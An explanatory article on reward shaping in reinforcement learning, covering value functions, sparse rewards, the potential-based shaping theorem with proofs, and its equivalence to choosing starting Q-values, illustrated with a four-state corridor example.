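# Reward shaping and who decides what a sparse-reward agent learns to value

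## Rewards, value functions and the learned critic

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In many tasks, the reward that defines success is rare. A chess program wins or loses only after dozens of moves, and a robot in a maze may be rewarded only if it gets out. Shaping adds rewards along the way so that the program can start learning before its first success. These extra rewards are chosen by the designer, the person or team that writes the reward function. They can greatly speed up learning, but they can also change what the program ends up pursuing. Understanding when this happens requires knowing how a learner turns rewards into preferences.

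### States, actions and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s' and returns a reward r, which is a single number. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

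Researchers model this arrangement as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat, because someone then has to rescue it. The chapter treats the computation of rewards as part of the environment, even when the hardware that does it is inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and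 the agent must not be able to change it.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s under a given policy. Its companion Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and where there are several they share the same V and Q. These optimal values satisfy a recursive relation, the Bellman optimality equation:

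V(s) = the maximum over actions a of the expected value of r + γV(s')

An agent that knows the optimal Q can pick the action with the highest Q in each state without planning ahead, because Q already accounts for future rewards.

A corridor has four states, s1 to s4, with a goal just beyond s4. The agent can step left or right, and a left step in s1 leaves it where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task), every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. A single right step from s4 reaches the goal, so the optimal value of s4 is 1. The goal is one step further from s3, so the optimal value of s3 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Multiplying by 0.9 for each further step gives 0.81 for s2 and 0.729 for s1.

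| State | Optimal V | Optimal Q, step right | Optimal Q, step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| s2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| s3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| s4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

Neither step from s2 gives an immediate reward, but the right step has a value of 0.81 and the left step 0.656. They differ only because a left step delays the reward, which is then discounted more. If γ were 1, all four states would have a value of 1, and an agent could move back and forth for any number of steps before reaching the reward without lowering its return. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise on this problem, in which a robot receives 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and doesn't get better at escaping. The designer also chooses the discount factor, and so influences the agent's preferences even before adding any shaping reward.

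### How a critic learns and what it does

The agent does not start out with this table and has to estimate it from experience. The part of the agent that does so is the critic. One method is to wait until an episode ends and average the returns that actually followed each state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After each step from s to s' with reward r, the critic computes an error

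δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

and moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards correcting it:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here V(s) is the critic's prediction of the return before the step, and r + γV(s') is a prediction of the same return made one step later, using the actual reward r from that step. Similarly, a driver who expected a 30-minute trip home but is stuck in traffic after 25 minutes raises the estimate before arriving. The terminal state always has value 0 because no reward can follow it.

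The method updates each estimate using another estimate. For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, the estimates still converge to the true values with probability 1, provided the agent keeps visiting every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. This guarantee does not hold in general for the large neural networks that replace the table in most modern systems.

Learned values can drive behaviour in two main ways. In Q-learning, the agent estimates Q directly, using the error r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. An actor-critic agent has a critic that learns V and an actor that holds the policy. The actor learns from the critic's error, δ. If δ is positive, the last action turned out better than expected and the actor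 makes it more probable; if δ is negative, the actor makes it less probable.

Suppose the critic in the corridor has already learned the optimal values and the agent is in s2. A right step gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, as expected. A left step gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. The environment gives no reward for either step, but the actor still receives a correction for going left. A good critic thus turns one reward at the end of the corridor into feedback at every step.

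### Sparse and dense rewards

The task reward is the reward that defines the task, before any shaping. It is a sparse outcome reward if it is zero almost everywhere and is given only for the final result, as in the corridor. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. For example, a walking robot rewarded in proportion to its forward motion has a dense reward, because it gets feedback at every step on whether it is doing better or worse.

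A reward can be frequent but uninformative. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a common scheme in which the agent receives −1 at every step until it is within a set tolerance of its goal, and 0 once it is there. Outside that tolerance, the agent receives the same reward whether it moves towards the goal or away from it. The survey rightly treats this as a sparse reward.

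*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that when a sparse-reward task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, all failed attempts have the same total reward, so nothing guides the search until the agent first reaches a goal. If the critic in the corridor starts with all values at 0, every step short of the goal gives a TD error of δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Neither the critic nor the actor changes, so the agent keeps moving at random until it first reaches the goal.

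How long an agent takes to reach the goal by chance depends on the task. An agent that starts in s1 and steps left or right with equal probability needs 20 steps on average, while the optimal policy needs 4. For a corridor of n states the average is n(n + 1), or 10,100 steps for 100 states, which is slow but feasible. If every left step sent the agent back to s1, it would have to step right n times in a row, and the average would be 30 steps for 4 states and about 2.1 million for 20.

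The agent learns little even from its first success. With α at 0.5, the step from s4 into the goal gives δ = 1 and raises the value of s4 from 0 to 0.5, while the values of s1, s2 and s3 stay at 0. The value spreads to these earlier states only on later visits. After a long successful run, the agent also has to work out which of its many actions led to the success, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

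It is less obvious which property of a sparse reward slows learning. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports that only a handful of studies on the subject define reward sparsity, let alone justify calling it a problem. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) distinguishes spatial sparsity, which is how small the rewarded region is, from temporal sparsity, which is how many time steps pass before the reward arrives. In its mathematical model of an agent learning to reach a target, spatial sparsity slows learning far more. When the agent's usual endpoint lies well outside the rewarded region, the part of the learning equation that depends on reward becomes exponentially small. The learning time therefore grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, whereas under typical assumptions the number of time steps hardly affects it.

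This suggests that a small target is a worse obstacle than a long delay, at least for tasks that resemble the model. The corridor that sends the agent back to s1 does not resemble the model. Each additional step there is another chance to lose all progress, so the corridor's length matters very much.

One remedy is to replace the sparse reward with a dense one, for example by rewarding the agent according to its distance from the goal. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* recommends this as reasonable but warns that it can create artificial local optima, where every small change looks worse even though the agent is still some way from the goal. In a maze, for example, the cell nearest the exit in a straight line may be a dead end.

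### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943 the psychologist B. F. Skinner, with Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a small wooden ball with its beak. They waited for a swipe to reward, but none came, so they began rewarding anything that looked remotely like one, at first perhaps just a glance at the ball, and gradually raised the standard. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball around the box. Skinner called this shaping, by analogy with a sculptor working clay.

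In the 1990s, robot learning researchers, including Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, adopted the word "shaping" for training machines. Skinner changed the requirement for a reward as the animal improved, and some work in reinforcement learning still does this by starting with easy versions of a task. But "reward shaping" now usually means adding an extra reward F, the shaping reward, to the task reward while leaving the task unchanged.

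*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* describes reward shaping as the most straightforward of the three usual remedies for sparse rewards. The other two are intrinsic motivation, which includes rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, and hierarchical methods, which split a task into subgoals. Shaping requires the designer to know something about the task, and careless shaping can change which policy is optimal. Potential-based shaping, introduced in 1999, prevents this by restricting the form of the shaping reward F.

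### Effective values

The term "effective values" refers to the ranking of options that drives an agent's choices when it acts. In a Q-learning agent, this ranking comes from the Q estimates. In an actor-critic agent, it comes from the policy, which the critic helps to train but which makes the same choices if the critic is removed after training.

Effective values differ from the reward function. At the start of training in the corridor, the reward function already makes stepping right optimal in every state, but the agent's estimates are all 0, so it has no preference. Halfway through training, it may have a preference in s4 and none in s1. If the designer adds a small bonus for every step right, the agent can come to prefer right in s1 within a few moves, long before it has seen the goal. A trained critic would lead to the same choice, but the preference would then be learned from the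 one reward at the end instead of supplied directly by the designer.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* argues that the reward should tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise find ways to take pieces but lose the game. On this view, a designer who knows something useful about how to reach the goal should put it into the agent's initial policy or initial value function, which can then rank the agent's options even when the task reward is zero at most steps. An agent that starts without such knowledge has to search at random, which takes 20 steps on average in the small corridor and about 2.1 million in the twenty-state version where every mistake leads back to the start.

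## Potential-based shaping and the proof that it preserves optimal behaviour

A designer who knows something about the route to the goal can also put that knowledge into the reward without changing which policy is best, provided the extra reward takes a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that extra reward of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, and that no other kind of added reward guarantees this. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus established a result similar to the first of these in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

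### The shaping term

The designer first gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, as a guess at how promising the state is. The shaping reward for a move from s to s' is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent trains on r + F instead of r.

Take the four-state corridor again, with γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 for entering the goal. Suppose the designer knows only that the goal lies to the right, and chooses potentials of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The goal itself has potential 0, because the guarantee can fail if terminal states have other potentials. The agent now receives these rewards, task reward included:

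| State | Potential | Reward for a right step | Reward for a left step |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.6 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| s2 | 0.7 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| s3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| s4 | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.18 |

Stepping right from s4 earns the task reward of 1 plus a shaping reward of −0.9. The agent now gets a small reward or penalty from its first move.

The reward for a right step shrinks from 0.03 to 0.01 even though the potential rises by 0.1 each time. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, explain this by splitting F into two parts:

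F(s, s') = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

The first part measures progress and is 0.1 for each step to the right before the goal. The second part comes from discounting and becomes more negative as the potential rises, here from −0.07 to −0.09. If the corridor continued with potentials of 1.0 and 1.1, the next two steps to the right would earn shaping rewards of 0 and −0.01, so even steady progress can be penalised.

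An agent that walks straight from s1 to the goal has a shaped return of 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.81 × 0.01 + 0.729 × 0.1 = 0.129. Its return without shaping is 0.729. The difference is 0.6, the potential of s1.

### Proof from the Bellman equation

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, reproduces its proof in a few lines. The optimal Q of the original task satisfies

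Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s', a')]

where E is the average over the states s' that may follow. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γ max Q*(s', a')] − Φ(s)

Now add γΦ(s') inside the brackets and take it away again. Since Φ(s') is the same whichever action a' the agent takes next, the part taken away can go inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

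The two terms after r are the shaping reward F(s, s'). Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[r + F(s, s') + γ max Q̂(s', a')]

This is the Bellman optimality equation of the shaped task. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q̂ is the optimal Q of the shaped task.

In any given state, Q̂ is lower than Q* by the same number for every action. The action with the highest Q* therefore also has the highest Q̂, and the two tasks have the same optimal policies. The name for this property is policy invariance. In the corridor:

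| State | Original Q, right | Original Q, left | Shaped Q, right | Shaped Q, left | Lead of right over left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.129 | 0.056 | 0.073 |
| s2 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.11 | −0.044 | 0.154 |
| s3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.1 | −0.071 | 0.171 |
| s4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.19 |

The last column is the same with and without shaping. *Reward Shaping* expresses this using the advantage function, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Shaping lowers Q and V by the same amount, so the advantage does not change.

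Shaping can change which states have higher values. In the original task s4 is worth more than s1 (1 against 0.729), but in the shaped task it is worth less (0.1 against 0.129). This doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it only chooses between actions in its current state. But anyone who uses the shaped values to judge which states are good will be misled.

If the designer sets Φ equal to the optimal value function V*, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of 0. Each optimal step in the corridor then gives a reward of 0, and each mistake gives an immediate penalty. A left step from s2 gives −0.154, which equals the fully trained critic's TD error for that step because r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is the TD error formula with Φ in place of V. Klassen concludes that a designer looking for a good potential might try to approximate V*. But the theorem holds however poorly Φ approximates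 V*, even if Φ is highest at the wrong end of the corridor.

### Proof by telescoping

A second proof adds up the shaping rewards along a trajectory, the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T that the agent passes through. With discounting, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. Only the two ends remain:

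γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the trajectory ends in a terminal state with potential 0, the first term is 0. If it never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed to move an object depends only on its start and end points.

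Suppose the agent steps from s1 to s2, goes back to s1, and then walks to the goal. Each step from s1 to s2 earns 0.03, but the step back earns −0.16. The shaped return is −0.010 and the original return is 0.590, so the difference is again 0.6.

Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of course slides, shows that without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero. With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop of L steps that starts and ends in s add up to (γ^L − 1)Φ(s). This is positive whenever Φ(s) is negative, so an agent can gain shaping reward by going in circles. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly makes the weaker claim that no loop is profitable relative to the original objective.

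The corridor shows the difference if the designer lowers the four potentials by 1, to −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and leaves the goal at 0. Going from s1 to s2 and back now earns 0.13 − 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.076. An agent that repeats this forever collects 0.076 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.4 in shaping rewards. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects the same 0.4 and also gets the task reward.

The guarantee therefore applies to the whole discounted return, not to individual steps, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar stress. With the first set of potentials, suppose the goal gave a reward of only 0.3. Entering it from s4 would then give a shaped reward of 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, while a step left would give −0.18. Entering the goal is still the better choice, with a shaped Q of −0.6 against −0.657 for stepping left, because an agent that turns back will either take the large penalty later or wander forever, for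 a total return of −0.9. A learner that weighs only the next few rewards could easily step left instead.

The Bellman proof covers only policies that depend on the full state, but the telescoping proof also applies to agents that see only part of the state, such as a robot whose camera shows what is in front of it. The shaping rewards add up to the same total for every trajectory from a given start, so, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, it doesn't matter how the agent chose its actions or how much it could see. Shaping therefore leaves the difference in return between two policies with partial views unchanged, apart from a small error when a time limit cuts episodes short.

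### Near-optimal policies

Averaging over all the trajectories that a policy π may produce from s gives a result for every policy, not just the optimal ones:

V^π in the shaped task = V^π in the original task − Φ(s)

The same holds for Q. *Reward Shaping* derives this by working backwards from the final step of a fixed-length task. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the converse, that a change of reward is potential-based shaping if it adds the same constant to the return of every trajectory from a given state.

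This matters in practice because trained agents are rarely perfect. An agent in the corridor that steps right nine times out of ten has a value of 0.674 from s1, which is 0.055 below the optimum of 0.729. In the shaped task, its value from s1 is 0.074 and the optimum is 0.129, so the gap is again 0.055. A policy that is nearly optimal in one task therefore falls short of the optimum by the same small amount in the other.

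Shaping can, however, change the percentage of the optimal return that an agent achieves. The same agent achieves 92% in the original task and 57% in the shaped one. Someone monitoring training by the shaped return could badly misjudge how close the agent is to finished, and would do better to track the task reward separately.

### Why no other form is always safe

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the second half of the theorem: if the added reward F is not potential-based, then there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original task.

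The theorem shows that a harmful environment exists for each such F, but not whether F does harm in the designer's actual environment. Shaping that is not potential-based can also be safe when the designer knows more about the environment or restricts the shaping reward in some other way. Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take the theorem to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based.

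A bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right, and none for a step to the left, illustrates both points. Starting from s4, an agent that enters the goal collects 0.1, while one that moves back and forth between s4 and s3 forever collects a discounted total of 0.474. Under potential-based shaping both totals would equal −Φ(s4), so no potential can produce this bonus.

When the goal gives a reward of 1, the bonus does not change the optimal policy, because entering the goal from s4 is worth 1.1 and moving back and forth forever is worth 0.474. With the same corridor and bonus but a goal reward of 0.3, entering the goal is worth only 0.4, so the best policy in the shaped task is to keep moving back and forth and never finish.

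Jenner and colleagues give a general proof. Suppose that some F leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment and for every task reward, including a reward of 0 everywhere. Every policy is optimal when the task reward is 0, so every policy must still be optimal when F is the only reward. F therefore cannot depend on the action, because if two actions led from s to the same s' but had different shaping rewards, a policy that chose the one with the lower reward would not be optimal.

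Any two endless routes from a state s must also have the same discounted sum of shaping rewards. Otherwise there would be an environment in which the agent could choose between them, and only one choice would be optimal. Call this shared sum −Φ(s). A route that begins with a step from s to s' has the sum F(s, s') plus γ times the sum from s', so

−Φ(s) = F(s, s') − γΦ(s')

Rearranging gives F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Any F that is safe everywhere is therefore potential-based, and we can compute its potential from the sums.

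An F that is not potential-based must then have two routes from the same state with different sums, or two actions that lead to the same state with different rewards. Suppose the agent must choose between routes A and B, where A collects 0.2 more in shaping rewards and B's task reward is worth 0.1 more. B is the better choice in the original task, but with shaping added A leads by 0.1. Every optimal policy for the shaped task therefore chooses A and is suboptimal in the original task.

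The 1999 version of this result applies to a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works, and the environment in which shaping does harm may allow a move from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. Someone training an agent on a grid may not know where the walls are, but does know that the agent can't jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues proved that such partial knowledge does not make shaping rewards safe if they aren't potential-based. Their proof requires only that the agent could have a separate action for each possible next state. A designer who knows the exact environment can sometimes use these rewards safely, as the corridor with a goal reward of 1 shows.

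### Which reward changes affect what

Potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies but changes the Q-values. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) extended this kind of analysis to many other objects that depend on a reward function. They were interested in programs that infer a reward from data, such as an expert's behaviour or people's comparisons between pairs of video clips. If two rewards would produce exactly the same data, such a program can't tell them apart, however much data it has.

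Their catalogue also includes two other kinds of change. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 0 are interchangeable with rewards of 0.5 each. Unlike potential-based shaping, redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so a change that is harmless in one environment may not be in another.

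The table lists the main results for a fixed environment. The last row comes from Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

| Object | Reward changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Q-function | Redistribution |
| Policy that favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones (Boltzmann policy) | Redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| Set of optimal policies | All of the changes in the last row, and many more |
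| Returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 in every starting state, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only changes to impossible steps |
| Ranking of all policies from best to worst | Redistribution, potential-based shaping and positive scaling |

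The Boltzmann policy chooses each action with a probability that depends on its advantage. Shaping does not change advantages, so it does not change this policy. No amount of watching such an agent would therefore show whether it was following the task reward or a shaped version of it.

Comparing fragments does reveal shaping, because a fragment can end in a state whose potential is not 0. Under the corridor's task reward, a step from s3 to s4 and a step from s4 back to s3 both have a return of 0. Under the shaped reward, their returns are 0.01 and −0.18. A person who judged these fragments by the shaped reward would therefore prefer the first, while one who used the task reward would have no preference.

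The set of optimal policies stays the same under the widest range of reward changes. Skalse and colleagues show that a new reward preserves this set exactly when there is a value function ψ for which the expected value of r + γψ(s') equals ψ(s) for each optimal action and is less than ψ(s) for every other action. In the corridor with a goal reward of 1, the bonus of 0.1 per right step meets this condition, with ψ equal to 1.073, 1.081, 1.09 and 1.1 along the corridor.

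Preserving the optimum is a weak requirement, however, if training never reaches it. Skalse and colleagues suggested that preserving the ranking of all policies may be prudent, but left open which changes to the reward preserve it. Skalse and Abate then proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of the three changes in the table's last row.

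The bonus for right steps fails this stricter test, as two poor policies that start in s1 show. One steps right only one time in ten but eventually reaches the goal, so its value in the original task is 0.0008. The other walks to s4 and then moves back and forth between s4 and s3 forever, so its value is 0. The bonus raises the first policy's value to 0.101 and the second's to 0.616. Walking straight to the goal is still better than both, but training that has found only these two policies so far would favour the one that never reaches the goal.

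## Why potential-based shaping equals choosing the starting values

The invariance theorem covers which policies are optimal once training is complete, but not how shaping affects learning along the way. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for an agent that keeps its Q-values in a table, potential-based shaping rewards have the same effect as adding the potential to the starting Q-values and leaving the rewards unchanged.

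### Two learners, one set of updates

The proof compares two Q-learning agents. The first starts with a table Q₀ and trains on the shaped reward r + F. The second trains on the task reward r alone, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Both agents have the same learning rate α and sequence of steps.

Let D(s, a) be the total change in the first agent's entry for (s, a) since training began, and D'(s, a) the total change in the second agent's entry. Both are 0 at the start. Suppose they are still equal everywhere at some later point, and both agents then process a step from s to s'. The first agent's error is

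δ = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

and the second agent's error is

δ' = r + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so it can move outside the maximum, where the discount factor multiplies it to give γΦ(s'). The two errors are then identical. Both tables change by αδ, so D and D' remain equal after this step and, by induction, after every step. The result also holds for other temporal-difference methods, such as Sarsa, which uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the maximum.

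In the corridor with potentials of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, let Q₀ be 0. When the agents step from s3 to s4, the first has an error of 0.01 because that is its shaping reward and all its estimates are 0. The second receives no reward, but its estimates give 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.01. The table continues the example with α at 0.5:

| Step | Error for both | First agent's Q (shaped) | Second agent's Q (not shaped) |
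|---|---|---|---|
| s3 to s4 | 0.01 | 0 → 0.005 | 0.8 → 0.805 |
| s4 to goal | 0.1 | 0 → 0.05 | 0.9 → 0.95 |
| s3 to s4 again | 0.05 | 0.005 → 0.03 | 0.805 → 0.83 |
| s3 to s2 | −0.17 | 0 → −0.085 | 0.8 → 0.715 |

The second agent's entries are always higher by exactly Φ(s).

### Why the two agents also act alike

Identical updates lead to identical behaviour if the agents choose actions in a suitable way. Wiewiora calls a policy advantage-based if its action probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, so that adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Three common policies qualify:

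- A greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q.
- An ε-greedy policy does the same, except that with a small probability ε it takes a random action.
- A softmax policy, also known as a Boltzmann policy, takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random.

After the four steps in the table, the value of stepping right from s3 is 0.115 higher than the value of stepping left for both agents. Both therefore step right every time under greedy selection and 76% of the time under softmax selection with τ = 0.1.

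The two agents have the same action probabilities at the first step and after any shared history, so any given course of training is as likely for one agent as for the other. Two separate training runs will still differ by chance.

### A first guess that experience can overwrite

A designer who chooses a potential therefore chooses the agent's first guess about each state's value. The guess does not rank the actions within a state, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to each. An agent in s3 starts with no preference between left and right, and forms one only after trying a step and comparing the result with the guess.

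In the corridor, stepping right raises the estimate for that action and stepping left lowers it, so a greedy agent steps left at most once from each state. If it breaks ties at random, it first reaches the goal after 7.5 steps on average, compared with 20 for an agent without shaping whose estimates all start at 0.

The agent then corrects the guess through experience. Suppose the designer had wrongly set Φ(s4) to 5. In the second agent's table, the estimate for entering the goal from s4 would start at 5 and move halfway to the true value of 1 with each visit. After ten visits it would be within 0.004 of the true value. Errors in earlier states take longer to fade because their updates also use the estimates for later states.

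The agent receives the bonus of 0.1 again on every right step, so its estimates converge to values that include the bonus. A permanent bonus can therefore influence the agent's effective values for good, whereas a potential lets the designer influence them early in training. A badly chosen potential can still have a lasting effect in states that the agent stops visiting, because the estimates there no longer change.

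If Φ equals V*, a critic that starts at 0 already has the optimal state values of the shaped task, which is why Klassen says this potential would make learning easy. A Q-learner still has to learn which actions are mistakes. In the corridor, it needs to step left once from each state. After that, every left step has a negative value and every right step has a value of 0.

A poor guess slows the agent down. With α again at 0.5 and the original potentials, a greedy agent that steps left whenever its estimates are tied first reaches the goal in 11 steps. If the designer puts the potentials in the wrong order, with 0.9 in s1 falling to 0.6 in s4, it takes 34 steps because the agent keeps turning back towards s1 until repeated visits have lowered the estimates there. Once it enters the goal, the estimate for that step rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the highest in the table.

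Potentials estimated from data can be misleading too. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) describe a robot learning to walk down a hallway. At the start of the hallway, the optimal value is 5.0 when the robot is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable. Estimates from recordings of an incompetent walker are −23 for the unstable state and −42 for the stable one, so a potential based on them penalises the robot for regaining its balance.

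### Optimistic and pessimistic starts

The level of the starting values matters as well as their order. Starting values are optimistic if they are above the true optimal values and pessimistic if they are below them. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with one state and two actions, which give rewards of 0.1 and 1. If both estimates start at 0, a greedy agent picks an action at random, the estimate for that action rises, and the agent repeats it forever. Half the time this is the worse action. If both estimates start at 2, the estimate for the first action the agent tries falls, so it tries the other one next. After a few more tries, it settles on the better action.

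Wiewiora notes that an agent with pessimistic starting values may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. Optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time in a deterministic environment. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that either changing the starting values or penalizing each action is enough to make such searches tractable. The penalty works because it makes all the true values negative, so starting values of 0 become optimistic.

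Pessimistic potentials can trap an agent even when they rank the states correctly. After being lowered by 1, the corridor's potentials run from −0.4 in s1 to −0.1 in s4. A left step in s1 leaves the agent where it is and earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.4 = 0.04. If a greedy agent happens to step left first, its estimate for that action rises above 0 while its estimate for stepping right stays at 0, so it steps left forever. In the equivalent agent without shaping, s1 starts at −0.4. Staying put gives a return of 0, which is better than that starting value, so the agent has no reason to try anything else. The theorem guarantees that walking to the goal is still the optimal policy, but this agent never learns it.

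Li and colleagues require an optimistic potential, one at least as high as the optimal value but no higher than the largest possible return. For an agent whose Q-values start at 0, shaping with such a potential is equivalent to starting with optimistic Q-values. They prove a better bound on the total reward their algorithm loses during learning. For actions that the potential helps rule out, the bound grows with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth.

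They tested this in grid worlds where wind could push the agent into lava. Some of the recorded demonstrators could see the wind and took risky routes when it was calm, but the learning agent could not see it. In a maze with three coins, potentials based on the demonstrators' raw values led to the optimal action in 24% to 33% of states, while a potential designed to be an upper bound on the optimal value led to it in 90%. In an empty grid without lava, the difference was small, with 76% for the upper bound and 72% to 74% for the raw values.

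These results come from three runs per setting. The algorithm also uses the potential to cap its value estimates and set the size of its exploration bonus, so the gain can't be credited to the shaping rewards alone.

### How a constant offset changes learning

A potential must be 0 in terminal states, but the designer can add the same constant to it in all other states without changing how it ranks them. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) examines how this constant interacts with the agent's starting Q-values.

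Suppose every estimate starts at the same number Q_init. When the agent first takes an action that doesn't end the episode, the error is r + F + γQ_init − Q_init. The estimate therefore rises if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q_init

and falls if r + F is smaller. For the shaping to guide exploration, steps to a higher potential should meet this condition and other steps should not. Adding a constant c to the potential changes F by (γ − 1)c, so the designer can choose c to correct a mismatch. Where ordinary steps have a task reward of 0, the correct constant is −Q_init. This also follows from Wiewiora's result, since only the sum of the starting value and the potential matters.

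The trapped agent in the corridor had a Q_init of 0 and potentials that were 1 too low. Adding 1 to the potentials lowers the reward for staying in s1 from 0.04 to −0.06, which removes the agent's incentive to repeat that step.

Müller and Kudenko first tested a Q-learner with the ideal potential, Φ = V*, in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Those that started at 0 converged quickly but took much longer to become stable, because correct actions and untried actions both had a value of 0. A slightly pessimistic starting value fixed this, because the value of the first correct action then rose above those of untried actions. The paper gives this starting value as 0.01, but by its reasoning it should be −0.01.

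They then used a potential based on the distance to the goal, with γ at 0.95 and a task reward of 1 at the goal. For starting values of −1, 0 and 1, the matching constants are 1, 0 and −1. Only the matching combinations converged to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, so an unsuitable constant cancelled the benefit of a potential that perfectly indicated the way to the goal.

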